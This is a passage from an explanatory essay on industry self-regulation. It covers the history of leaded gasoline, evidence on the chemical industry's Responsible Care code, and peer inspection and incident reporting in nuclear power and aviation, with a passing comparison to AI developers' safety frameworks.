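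Kehoe had not defined it either, and he and his critics had options between a ban and unrestricted sale. For example, Ethyl could have sold the fuel in a few cities while independent scientists measured lead in the air and in children's blood, and expanded only if the levels stayed low. The committee partly provided for this by asking for continued public research. Without that research, growing sales were not evidence that the fuel was safe.

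### Whether there was another way to stop the knock

When Kehoe appealed to the additive's importance, he assumed that it had no good substitute. In April 1925, Midgley told chemists that "so far as science knows at the present time", tetraethyl lead was the only material available for the purpose.

Kovarik shows that Midgley knew there were alternatives to lead. In October 1921 Midgley drove a high-compression car from Dayton to Indianapolis on a 30% alcohol blend, and in a 1922 engineering paper he wrote that alcohol and benzene reduced knocking. Standard Oil was selling a benzene blend around Baltimore and Washington, and a Commerce Department report from May 1925 listed about two dozen countries that used other antiknock fuels, mostly alcohol blends. At the conference, Kettering conceded that alcohols allowed high compression without knock, but said this could not be done for "the great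 volume of fuel". When Hamilton told him in the hallway that there were thousands of better things than lead, he offered her twice her salary to name one.

Historians disagree about how much this matters. Rosner and Markowitz wrote in 1989 that tetraethyl lead allowed the car to develop essentially as we know it, and a 1986 textbook on lead toxicology stated that nobody had found a cost-effective alternative. Kovarik thinks such writers accepted the industry's claims without question.

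He is right that other antiknock fuels existed and that Ethyl's leaders misled the public about them, but it is less certain that any of them could have replaced lead nationwide at a similar price. Alcohol had to make up 10% to 20% of the fuel to do what a trace of lead did. Kettering expected Americans to burn 12 billion gallons of gasoline in 1925, so even a 10% blend would have needed 1.2 billion gallons of alcohol a year. Midgley had estimated that making alcohol from farm waste cost two dollars a gallon, while the Ford Motor Company told a member of the committee that alcohol cost between 10 and 20 cents. Midgley also estimated that benzene from coal could have met only about a fifth of the demand, and benzene later turned out to cause cancer.

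Competition between leaded gasoline and alcohol blends was not fair, so the market did not settle the question. In the late 1930s about 2,000 filling stations sold an alcohol blend called Agrol at the same price as leaded gasoline, though it cost dealers an extra penny to handle. The Agrol plant closed by 1939. But Ethyl had been refusing to supply its additive to dealers who used alcohol in other fuels, until the Supreme Court ruled against the company in 1940. The committee could at least have kept the question open. One of its members, C.-E. A. Winslow of Yale, recommended an intensive search for less poisonous additives, but Needleman and Gee note that the final report omitted his recommendation.

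### Clair Patterson's measurements

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology, came to challenge Kehoe's idea of natural lead through his work on dating the Earth. Uranium decays into lead at a known rate, so he needed to measure tiny amounts of lead in meteorites. His samples kept picking up lead from the air, clothing and even his own hair. He developed much stricter ways of keeping his laboratory clean, and realised that earlier researchers had mistaken modern contamination for the natural level.

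In 1965 Patterson published estimates of natural lead levels. He calculated that air had contained about 0.0005 micrograms of lead per cubic metre before industry, and that the air of American cities now contained about 2,000 times as much, or roughly 1 microgram. He put the amount of lead in the average American's body at about 100 times the natural level. Kehoe, using volunteers in test chambers, had judged air with about 100 micrograms per cubic metre to be safe, which was about 100 times Patterson's figure for city air.

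Patterson had shown that the typical level of lead was not natural, which removed the main support for Kehoe's second step. He had not shown that anyone was ill, but he inferred that the public was suffering "severe chronic lead insult". He argued that classic lead poisoning was only the extreme end of a range of effects, most of which doctors could not yet detect. Kehoe reviewed the paper before publication and called Patterson "woefully ignorant", but favoured printing it so that others could demolish its conclusions.

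Both men testified to a Senate committee in June 1966. Kehoe said he saw no reasonable basis for anxiety about lead in the air. Patterson told the senators that public health agencies violated their duties when they worked with industry to decide whether the public was in danger. Members of his university's board with ties to the oil industry pressed for his dismissal, and he lost research funding. Later work on polar ice and deep-sea sediments confirmed that most of the lead in the recent layers came from human activity.

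### What happened when the lead came out

By the early 1970s, more than 270,000 tons of lead a year went into American gasoline. Use then fell, partly because lead ruins catalytic converters, which most new American cars had from 1975, and partly because of federal limits. Kehoe had held that people's lead came mainly from food and water and posed no problem. If he had been right about the source, the fall should have made little difference to the amount of lead in their blood.

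Reducing the lead in gasoline made a large difference to Americans' blood lead. The National Health and Nutrition Examination Survey, in which federal staff test a representative sample of Americans, found that average blood lead fell 37% between early 1976 and early 1980, from 14.6 to 9.2 micrograms per decilitre, while the lead used in gasoline fell by roughly half. By 1988–1991 the average was 2.8. Gasoline does not account for the whole decline, because food companies were also phasing out lead solder in cans. But in the first four years, blood lead followed gasoline lead closely.

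Even the 1976 average was less than a fifth of Kehoe's threshold for adults, so by his standard the ordinary American had never been in danger. Researchers have since linked lead to damage to children's brains at and below 5 micrograms per decilitre, which is just over a third of the 1976 average. Needleman and Gee report that there appears to be no safe level for the developing brain.

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben estimated in 2022 that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 points per person. They calculated this from blood surveys and records of gasoline use, and the total includes losses from other sources of lead, such as paint. Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in July 2021, more than 98 years after the first sale.

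## Responsible Care: the chemical industry's code of conduct

In October 1989, American chemical manufacturers made Responsible Care, a code of conduct, a condition of membership in their trade association. This was more formal than the self-regulation of leaded gasoline, which rested largely on one company's promise and data from its own laboratory. By then the US government was collecting emissions and accident records from both members and non-members, so economists could later check whether the code had made plants cleaner or safer.

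### Bhopal and a shared reputation

In 1984 a chemical leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole chemical industry's reputation. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%, while the unfavourable share grew from 40% to 58%. The public did not distinguish one chemical company from another, except for people living within a few miles of a plant.

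A careless company's accidents could therefore hurt careful companies too. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical firm did more harm to other firms after a major industry crisis, and less once Responsible Care had begun. The programme seems to have protected the industry's reputation, but it could have done that without protecting people who lived near the plants.

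Whether an industry writes such a code may depend more on public distrust than on the danger it poses. Nash points out in *Industry Codes of Practice* that drug makers had no plans for one, although a 1998 study had attributed more than 100,000 American deaths a year to drug side effects. Patients notice when a medicine makes them better, but chemical manufacturers mostly sell to other manufacturers, so the public hears about their accidents and rarely thinks about their products.

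### What members promised

The trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, is now the American Chemistry Council. Its roughly 180 member companies accepted ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices. The codes covered relations with neighbours, pollution, the safety of chemical processes, workers' health, transport, and what customers did with the products.

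The codes specified what managers had to organise but set no limit on what a plant could emit. The pollution code, for example, required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox note that a company could comply by redesigning its production process or using less paper in its offices. The difference between requiring management practices and limiting outcomes also matters for AI developers' safety frameworks.

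The association enforced the code gently. Each year a company assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. One board member called this approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". According to Nash, only a hired consultant knew at first how individual members were doing. In 1996 the board set a deadline of December 1999 for full adoption and began giving the names of laggards to one of its committees. In 2000 it decided to rank all 191 members on parts of the code and circulate the ranking among them. Some companies reportedly resigned under pressure, but the association said it had expelled nobody.

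Members could also ask a team of industry managers and outsiders, including someone from the local community, to review their programme. The team checked whether a company had, for example, a written plan for a chemical spill on the road, but not whether the plan worked. About half the members had had a review by July 2000, and each company decided who could see the report.

Campaigners tested one of the code's commitments, to make safety and environmental policies public. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, recount that in 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a consumer organisation, telephoned 192 members' plants with nine questions about their policies. Only about one plant in ten answered all nine. When the group repeated the exercise in 1998, a quarter of the plants were willing and able to give the information the code required.

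### Two predictions about members

A code without penalties might still work. Chief executives meet regularly, and those whose plants lag may be embarrassed in front of the others. Managers who fill in forms about their neighbours' safety for years may come to care about it. Members can also show each other cheaper ways to cut waste. King and Lenox reasoned that if these influences are strong, members should improve faster than non-members, and the worst members should improve most.

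The opposite prediction starts from the fact that outsiders cannot easily tell a good member from a bad one. A dirty company then has a good reason to join, since membership makes it look like the clean ones. Membership may also protect it legally, because after an accident it can tell a court that it followed accepted practice. Once it has joined, it can reduce its efforts. If enough companies do this, polluters will be overrepresented among members, and members will improve at the same rate as non-members or more slowly.

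### Emissions from 3,606 plants

King and Lenox tested these predictions in a 2000 study using the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal database to which American factories have reported their releases of listed chemicals since 1987. The sample covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Members owned about a third of the plants, although only 130 companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996.

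King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, because simply adding up pounds would have been misleading. They took the weights from the federal rules on accidental spills, under which a pound of arsenic counts for as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated normal emissions for each plant's size, branch of the industry and year, and scored the plant by how far its emissions were above or below that estimate.

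Companies that were dirtier than others in their branch were more likely to be members in 1990, as the second theory predicts. But judging by the model's coefficients, typical differences in company size and in how dirty the branch was each mattered more than twice as much as a typical difference in how dirty a company was for its branch. Large companies in dirty branches had the most reputation to lose, so they would probably also have joined a sincere effort to clean up the industry.

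The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the whole period, and an association could easily credit that fall to its code. King and Lenox instead estimated, in four ways, how much the yearly rate of reduction rose from 1990 onwards compared with 1987–1989. The figures below are in percentage points a year, and each figure in the members' column is the sum of two published coefficients.

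| Comparison | Speed-up among non-members | Speed-up among members |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 10.8 | 1.7 |
| Companies, each compared with itself over time | 11.9 | 1.1 |
| Plants | 13.1 | 5.7 |
| Plants, each compared with itself over time | 19.3 | 10.7 |

King and Lenox conclude that members were improving no faster than they had before the programme. The company figures support this better than the plant figures, in which members' improvement also appears to have sped up. But in all four comparisons, non-members' improvement sped up by about 7 to 11 points more.

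A second measure tracked each company's position relative to its branch of the industry. Members lost ground each year by about a ninth of the typical variation in companies' yearly changes, a small effect. When King and Lenox compared each company with itself, the estimate was still negative but no longer distinguishable from zero. They therefore see only weak evidence that membership slowed improvement, and are more confident that it did not speed it up.

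Even this more cautious conclusion has gaps. Comparing each company with itself over time removes lasting differences between companies, but the result then depends on the few that joined or left during those years. The models also explain less than 7% of the variation in companies' progress, partly because emissions tend to drop suddenly when a plant installs new equipment and then stay level for years. In *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger add that King and Lenox estimated plant size from output figures that some plants misreported. For example, a plant whose output had fallen by 20% might enter 0.8, 8 or 80.

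King and Lenox suggest that Responsible Care could also have drawn public attention to non-members, who then cleaned up. Comparing members with non-members would then hide a real benefit. The data in their study neither rule this out nor show that it happened.

### Why members had more accidents

Bhopal was an accident, so it is fairer to judge the programme on accidents as well as routine emissions. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. Between 1988 and 2001, members' plants had 1.59 such accidents per 100 plants a year and other plants had 1.12, so at first sight, joining Responsible Care raised a plant's accident rate by about 42%.

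This comparison suffers from a selection effect, meaning that members and non-members already differed before the members joined. Members' plants were much bigger, averaging 264 employees against 102 elsewhere in the same researchers' pollution data. Dividing the accident rates by these averages gives roughly 6 serious accidents a year per 100,000 workers at members' plants and 11 at the others, so changing the unit of use from a plant to a worker reverses the ranking. The calculation is crude, because the accident and pollution samples are not identical and large plants differ from small ones in more than headcount.

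Researchers can adjust for size, union membership or past inspections because these are recorded, but they cannot adjust directly for unrecorded factors. Managers who know their reactors are old and unreliable may join to deflect criticism, and the accidents that follow will make the programme look useless. Unusually careful managers may also join, which will make it look better than it is.

Economists often deal with this problem by using an instrumental variable, which is something that pushes people towards joining but has no other connection with the result. Suppose the Red Cross offers a first-aid course in a town where accident-prone families are the keenest to enrol. Families who took the course may then have more injuries than others even if it works. But the hall is on the east side of town, so 60% of eastern families enrol and only 20% of western ones. If the two sides are otherwise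 alike, any difference in injuries between them must come from the extra enrolment. Say that each year there are 8 injuries per 100 eastern families and 10 per 100 western ones. The effect of the course is the difference in injuries divided by the difference in enrolment:

(8 − 10) / (0.60 − 0.20) = −5

So the course prevents 5 injuries a year for every 100 families who take it. The side of town is the instrumental variable. It is possible to check that it affects enrolment, but not to prove that it affects injuries only through enrolment. If eastern houses are newer and have safer stairs, the calculation counts injuries that the stairs prevented as if the course had prevented them.

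For Responsible Care, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran used the share of a company's toxic emissions that federal law classes as hazardous air pollutants. The law required strict controls on these pollutants whether or not a company belonged to the programme, so a company with a high share could join at little extra cost and gain good publicity. Such companies did join more often. The researchers argue that the share has no direct effect on accidents, because the equipment that burns or absorbs fumes leaving a plant is separate from machine guards and from the controls that stop pressure building up.

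This correction reversed the sign of the result. Members' estimated accident rate was 4.31 per 100 plants a year without the programme and 1.32 with it, a reduction of 69%.

### How far to trust the correction

The estimate is significant only at the 10% level. If the programme did nothing, a result this strong would occur by chance between one time in twenty and one time in ten, and researchers usually want less than one in twenty. The analysis showed no clear effect on fatal accidents, of which there were only 110.

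There is also reason to doubt the size of the reduction. An accident rate of 4.31 without the programme would be almost four times the rate that non-members actually had. Members ran larger plants in more hazardous branches, so some difference is believable, but this one is very large. The researchers also ran the model on only the accidents that involved chemical processes or breaches of rules related to the code. For these, the model gives a rate of 6.70 without the programme. That cannot be right if the rate for all accidents is 4.31, because the total includes these accidents.

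Finger and Gamper-Rabindran also used a simpler method, matching members' plants with non-members' plants that had similar recorded characteristics. This gave a reduction of 0.66 accidents per 100 plants a year, less than a quarter of the main estimate. Matching ignores unrecorded differences, so this smaller estimate may be too low if the companies that joined tended to be more dangerous in unrecorded ways. The main estimate may be too high if the air pollution rules also made plants safer, for example if engineers rebuilding vents found and replaced worn pipes.

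Both methods suggest that the programme prevented some accidents between 1988 and 2001, and the rough figures per worker are consistent with that. But the benefit may not have lasted. When Li and colleagues applied a similar model to data from 1995 to 2010, they found no significant effect of membership on accidents. They suggest that the programme helped mainly in its early years, or that the rest of the industry later caught up.

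### More pollution, fewer accidents

The same two economists reached the opposite conclusion about pollution. Between 1990 and 2000, toxic air pollution per employee fell by 11.8% a year at members' plants and by 2.6% a year at others. The association could have truthfully quoted those figures, and they would have made the program look very successful. But members' plants polluted about three times as much per employee over the study period as a whole, so they may have had more easy improvements left to make.

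To correct for selection, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger again looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant in question. In their example, if local politics force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, membership becomes cheaper for the whole company, and if Dow joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member's plant too. The pressure in New Jersey does not directly reduce pollution in Louisiana, provided that Dow's engineers do not apply what they learn at one plant to the other. That is a fairly strong assumption about a single company.

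In the version of the study published in 2013, members' plants emitted 15.9% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across all plants was falling by about 4% a year, so membership offset roughly four years of typical reductions. In an earlier version with a smaller sample, the estimated effect on pollution per employee ranged from a 2% decrease to a 12% increase. The evidence that the programme did not noticeably reduce pollution is therefore stronger than the evidence that it increased it. If it did increase pollution, regulators may have inspected members less, or some companies may have treated joining as a substitute for cleaning up, but the study was not designed to identify the cause.

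Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the difference between the two results to how much a company gained from each goal. A serious accident causes about $26 million in property damage on average and can bring lawsuits and higher insurance premiums. Workers also want to avoid explosions, so they are likely to cooperate when senior managers start paying attention to safety. Cutting pollution, by contrast, often requires buying expensive equipment or redesigning a process. Several of the chemicals in the federal database had no legal limit, so emitting less of them saved a company little or nothing.

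This explanation is sensible and fits how the programme worked. Signed reports and meetings of chief executives can remind a company of something it already has reason to do, but they are less likely to persuade it to spend money to benefit people downwind. The explanation is still an inference from two average effects, because neither study measured how much individual plants stood to gain from each kind of improvement. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran conclude that governments should use such programmes to complement regulation.

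### Outside certification from 2005

King and Lenox argued in 2000 that self-regulation probably needs penalties administered by "informed outsiders". The association met part of this need in June 2002, when it approved compulsory certification by independent auditors. Certification began in 2005, and every member had to complete the first round by the end of 2007 and renew its certificate every three years.

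The certification requirement started for all members at about the same time, so researchers could compare the change among members with the change among non-members over the same years. For example, if members' accident rate fell by 3 and non-members' by 2, the estimated effect of certification would be a reduction of 1. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, applied this method to 1,136 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no statistically significant effect on accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019) covers 821 plants in the same years and reports no discernible effect on emissions.

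The accident analysis could have missed a modest benefit. Its 10,315 yearly records would contain only about 130 serious accidents if these were as common as in the earlier study, and those would be divided between members and non-members and between the years before and after 2005. In their 2014 paper, Li and colleagues offered another possible reason for the result, that every plant already had an interest in avoiding accidents, so an auditor had little to add. This cannot explain the result for emissions, where plants had plenty of room to improve.

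A more likely explanation for emissions is that auditors certified management practices. The pollution code still set no emission limit, so a company with excellent paperwork and high emissions could pass. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026) lists more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004 but does not give the number of failures.

Trade associations can be stricter than this. The National Association of Chemical Distributors, whose members store and deliver chemicals, wrote its own code in 1991. In 1995 it expelled three companies for refusing an outside review of their policies, and it later expelled nine more for refusing site audits. Nash attributes this strictness to the distributors' suppliers. Responsible Care required chemical manufacturers to check on the firms that handled their products, and a manufacturer that disliked what it found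 could switch to another firm. Nash reports that all 16 manufacturers in one set of interviews had begun auditing their carriers, though some said the code had changed little inside their own plants.

Distributors thus risked a real loss if they ignored their code, and so did nuclear plants, which industry inspectors could report to the federal regulator. But Nash found no studies of whether expelling distributors had made chemical handling safer.

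### Figures the association chooses

The American Chemistry Council also publishes its own evidence. The 2024 and 2025 editions of its *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* both give changes in members' performance since 2017.

| Measure | 2024 edition | 2025 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Sulphur oxides | emissions down 45% | emissions intensity down 39% |
| Nitrogen oxides | emissions down 19% | emissions intensity down 15% |
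| Hazardous air pollutants | up 2% | down 6% |
| Water consumed | down 5% | not given |
| Energy intensity | down 5% | down 5% |
| Greenhouse gas intensity | down 14% | down 14% |

For sulphur and nitrogen oxides, the association switched from reporting emissions to emissions intensity, which normally means emissions per unit of output. This is a change from total harm to a harm rate, in the terms used for road deaths, so readers cannot tell whether total emissions rose or fell between the two editions. The switch did not obviously make the industry look better, since the new percentages are smaller than the old ones, and the 2024 label may have been imprecise. But neither edition explains the change, and the association dropped the figure for water without comment.

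To its credit, the association published the 2% rise in hazardous air pollutants in 2024. In a footnote, it added that the number of facilities reporting such pollutants had also grown, by 14%, which means about 11% less pollution per reporting facility. But the 2% rise is more relevant to people who live near the plants, because they breathe the total. Neither edition compares members with similar companies outside the programme, so even a large improvement would not show that Responsible Care had caused it.

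The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Companies Deliver Third Consecutive Year of Record-Low Employee Safety Rate* (2026) does compare members with outsiders. Using federal statistics, the association stated that its members were "5x safer" than American manufacturing as a whole and "3x safer" than the wider chemical business. These are raw comparisons, like the 1.59 and 1.12 accidents per 100 plants, but these ones favour members. The association did not adjust for differences other than membership, such as the many between a large automated chemical plant and a small workshop. The fall of more than 26% in members' recorded injury rate since 2017 is more informative because it compares members with their own past, but it has no comparison group.

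In the same statement, the association's president, Chris Jahn, called safer operations "fundamental to enabling growth across the chemical industry". How much growth they could support depends on which estimate of the programme's effect is right. If Responsible Care cut accidents per plant by 69%, members could roughly triple their number of plants before total accidents returned to what they would have been without it. With the smaller matching estimate, growth of about 40% would cancel the reduction in accidents. Neither study found that the programme reduced pollution.

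## Nuclear power and aviation: learning from accidents under inspection

American nuclear plants and the world's airlines have become much safer since the 1970s, partly by studying their own failures. Their records are the best historical support for the idea that an industry can learn from experience and help to police itself. But both industries learned under government regulators that could stop a company from operating.

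### How nuclear plants inspect each other

On 28 March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated the accident wanted strict government standards, but it also told the industry to "set and police its own standards of excellence". That December the utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit that they fund and whose board consists mainly of their chief executives.

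They had a strong reason to do it. Utilities can make electricity in other ways, so the public could give up nuclear power after another accident. The title of Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the main study of INPO's early years, echoes a speech in which the head of Detroit Edison told other executives that "each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee". A company that ran its plants carefully could still lose its investment if another company's carelessness caused an accident.

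The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which in 2011 considered whether oil companies should copy INPO, described a typical INPO inspection. Of the roughly 20 team members, a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies' plants for that one visit. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site and up to two more writing and reviewing their findings. They watched operators handle simulated emergencies and examined how managers dealt with known faults. INPO inspected each site every two years, and the borrowed inspectors took what they had learned back to their own plants.

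The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) now spends less effort on plants that perform well. Large international peer reviews alternate with smaller INPO visits, according to the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026), which the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), prepared with INPO. The smaller visits have a basic team of four people, and INPO adds more where performance is weaker.

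INPO grades each site from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year, its president gathers the chief executives in a private room and shows them everyone's grades. Executives whose sites have a 4 have to explain themselves on the spot. One executive told Rees that the numbers hit him "right between the eyeballs", and called the method "management by embarrassment". Around 2010, about 40% of sites had a 1, most of the others had a 2, and no site had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

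INPO originally sent its reports to the whole industry to shame poor performers. Rees read dozens of these reports and concluded that the inspectors were "pulling their punches", because the chief executives who ran INPO were nervous about blunt criticism on paper. INPO then restricted each report to the plant's owner. James Ellis, a later head of INPO, said that this made discussions more candid, which is plausible. But the restriction also prevents people who live near a plant from seeing its grade or judging whether the plant deserves it. In 1985 a review that the utilities commissioned recommended naming the best and worst plants, and the industry refused.

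A bad grade also costs money, because the plants' owners insure their sites through a mutual company, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which sees INPO's ratings and charges less for sites with top grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and would probably risk losing its cover. INPO can suspend a member, but its *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007) states that INPO had never needed to.

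### Peach Bottom and the regulator as last resort

In December 1984, INPO inspectors began reporting serious problems at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant, where some employees were sleeping on the job. INPO followed up with more inspections, a stern letter from its president and a private meeting with the company's executives. None of this worked, and in 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. A panel of industry executives convened by INPO condemned the company's plan for restarting the plant, and the company's top managers lost their jobs. Taylor and Wolak (2012), in *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*, report that the new managers carried out INPO's reforms and that safety improved.

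Peer pressure failed at Peach Bottom for more than two years. It began to work after the company could no longer run its plant and needed the regulator's approval to restart it. By 2000 INPO had given the NRC its own assessment of a plant only twice, according to King and Lenox, but every utility knew that it could. Today, if INPO learns that a utility has broken federal rules without reporting it, INPO must make sure that the NRC finds out, while Responsible Care had no such arrangement.

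### Safer plants, with several possible causes

In the early 1980s, a typical American reactor shut down automatically about six times a year because a reading had gone outside safe limits. By 2007, most plants went a whole year without an automatic shutdown, and workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents had each fallen to a seventh of their former level. These are INPO's figures, but the regulator, the NRC, reports a similar trend. Its *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* (2022) says the average number of significant reactor events a year had been almost zero for more than 25 years.

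The industry also often cites the capacity factor, which is a plant's output as a share of the maximum it could produce. It rose from 63% to over 91% in the same period, but it is a poor measure of safety. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Maintenance* points out that plants achieved some of this increase by servicing safety equipment while the reactor was running, when the equipment would be unavailable in an accident.

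It is hard to say how much of the improvement was due to INPO. Every American nuclear operator has belonged to it since it began, so economists can't compare members with non-members as they did for Responsible Care. The NRC also changed after Three Mile Island, for example by stationing inspectors permanently at each site and requiring plants to report serious events immediately.

David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell (1996), in *Learning by Accident?*, found that the risk of an unplanned outage fell substantially after the NRC-led reforms. Most such outages begin with a sudden shutdown, which strains equipment and makes a serious accident more likely. Taylor and Wolak report from the same study that the risk had been falling at each plant since it opened, but fell faster after the accident. Experience alone therefore probably reduced the risk, and the reforms seem to have strengthened this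 effect. However, INPO and the new NRC rules were introduced together, so the timing cannot separate their effects.

The evidence is better for a 1988 NRC rule that made every operator carry out a probabilistic risk assessment, which means listing the ways equipment and people could fail and calculating how likely each combination is to cause an accident. *Managing Safety-Related Disruptions* used more than 25,000 monthly reports from 101 reactors between 1985 and 1998. After an operator submitted its assessment, its reactors had 8% to 27% fewer safety-related disruptions a month, allowing for lasting differences between reactors and for trends over time. The rate of recurring events may have fallen by 42%. Plants seem to have learned more from these events once the regulator made them do the analysis.

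Stricter licensing may also have helped. *Uranium Triangle* (2022) found that a 10% longer review before a reactor's operating licence was correlated with about 4% fewer reportable safety events later, even with many controls.

Changes in ownership are another possible cause. About half of American reactors passed from price-regulated utilities to independent power producers, and Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after the sales. *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* corrected what it considered problems in the data and methods of such studies and found a much smaller effect, which lost statistical significance when 2008 and 2009 were excluded. Mergers also cut the number of operators from 45 in 1995 to 25 by about 2012, and skilled operators took over more plants.

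Taylor and Wolak call INPO a major factor in the improvement. Peach Bottom makes that believable, but nobody seems to have measured INPO's share.

### From a near miss to a binding order

In December 1974 a TWA crew approaching Dulles airport near Washington misunderstood their clearance, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning TWA's.

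Since 1976, pilots in the United States have been able to report mistakes through the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, pays for the system, but the space agency NASA runs it because pilots were unwilling to admit mistakes to the body that could take away their licences.

Suppose a pilot misreads a confusing chart, descends a thousand feet too low, and reports it to NASA within ten days. If her mistake was unintentional and caused no accident, the FAA will normally not fine or suspend her, even if it learns about the mistake another way. NASA's analysts, many of them former pilots and controllers, may call her for details. They then remove her name and look for similar reports. If the chart has confused other crews, NASA sends an alert to the FAA or to whoever publishes the chart.

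NASA cannot make anyone change the chart, but the FAA can change the approach procedure for every airline. When the fault is in an aircraft, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, which makes it illegal to fly the affected aircraft without the required inspection or repair.

A different body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It has been fully independent of the FAA and the FAA's parent department since 1975, so it can criticise the regulator. It publishes its evidence, states the probable cause and recommends changes, which the FAA must respond to but does not have to accept. After the 1974 crash, the FAA clarified when a pilot cleared to approach may descend, and it required large airliners to carry an alarm that sounds when the aircraft is too close to the ground.

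NASA has received more than two million reports. Because they are voluntary, they cannot show how common a mistake is, and a rise in their number may only mean that pilots trust the system more. They are useful for finding hazards that nobody had thought to count.

### More flights and fewer deaths

In the 1950s there were 14 or 15 major airline accidents a year. According to the oil spill commission, flight operations grew ten- to twentyfold between 1955 and 1991, while accidents fell to four or five a year. The accident rate per flight must therefore have fallen by about 97% or 98%. American road deaths per mile, by contrast, fell too little between 1921 and 1966 to offset the growth in driving.

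The improvement has continued. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Jan Reig Torra (2024) calculated passengers' risk of being killed on a commercial flight worldwide.

| Period | Risk of death per boarding |
|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million |
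| 2018–2022 | 1 in 13.7 million |

The risk fell by a factor of 39. Passenger numbers grew roughly elevenfold between the early 1970s and 2019, so yearly deaths should have fallen to a little over a quarter of their earlier level. Airline accidents killed more than 2,000 people in 1972, the worst year on record. In 2024, the airlines' trade association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights, which killed 244 people on board.

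A single year's death toll is a weak measure of aviation safety, because one crash can change it so much. The toll was 72 in 2023. In 2025, two accidents alone, a collision over Washington in January and an Air India crash in June, killed 327 people, 19 of them on the ground.

### What made learning possible

A plane crash is obvious within minutes, and flight recorders usually help investigators reconstruct it. Lead from gasoline, by contrast, injured people slowly and left no sign that it was the cause. Nuclear power falls between the two. A meltdown is hard to miss, but cancers from a small release of radiation might take decades to appear and would look like any others. The industry dealt with this by counting warning signs such as automatic shutdowns, which engineers can investigate the same day.

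Learning from accidents also required investigators who were free to report unwelcome findings. Aviation is stronger on this than nuclear power because its safety board does not sell aircraft, run airlines or write the rules, whereas INPO answers to the companies it inspects. The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether INPO can be impartial when the industry pays for it. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) accused the NRC of favouring the industry and leaving some "high priority" safety issues open for nearly 20 years.

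Regulators also needed the power to compel repairs. An airline that ignores an airworthiness directive breaks the law, and a nuclear plant cannot run without the NRC's permission. The oil spill commission concluded that industry self-policing can supplement government oversight but not replace it. One of its examples was a voluntary American programme that from 2004 let large investment banks assess their own risks. The regulator ended the programme in 2008, after the banks had misjudged the housing market, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

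Finally, one company's accident hurt its competitors, so they shared an interest in safety. Only about 20% of Americans were willing to fly in the 1950s, and Boeing could not sell many airliners until the public thought flying was safe. This shared interest is weaker when a company can gain a lot by taking a risk alone. Taylor and Wolak note that the wholesale price of electricity in Texas reached $3,000 per megawatt-hour in the summer of 2011, while a nuclear plant's running costs were about $15. At that price, a 1,000-megawatt reactor earns about $3 million an hour, which gives its owner a strong reason to delay a safety shutdown.

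### Failures under inspection

In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a hole through the thick steel lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin inner lining was still holding back the pressure. Neither INPO's visiting teams nor the NRC's inspectors had caught the damage in time, and only luck had prevented an accident. INPO blamed the plant's safety culture, told every other plant to study the case, and later checked that they had.

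The Boeing 737 MAX is a worse failure, because 346 people died and the second crash came after a clear warning. The FAA had long let some employees of aircraft makers approve technical data on its behalf. In 2011 the oil spill commission praised this practice as "a good example of industry and government 'sharing' experts". The FAA had sound reasons to delegate, since it could not employ enough engineers to check everything, and flying had become much safer under the arrangement.

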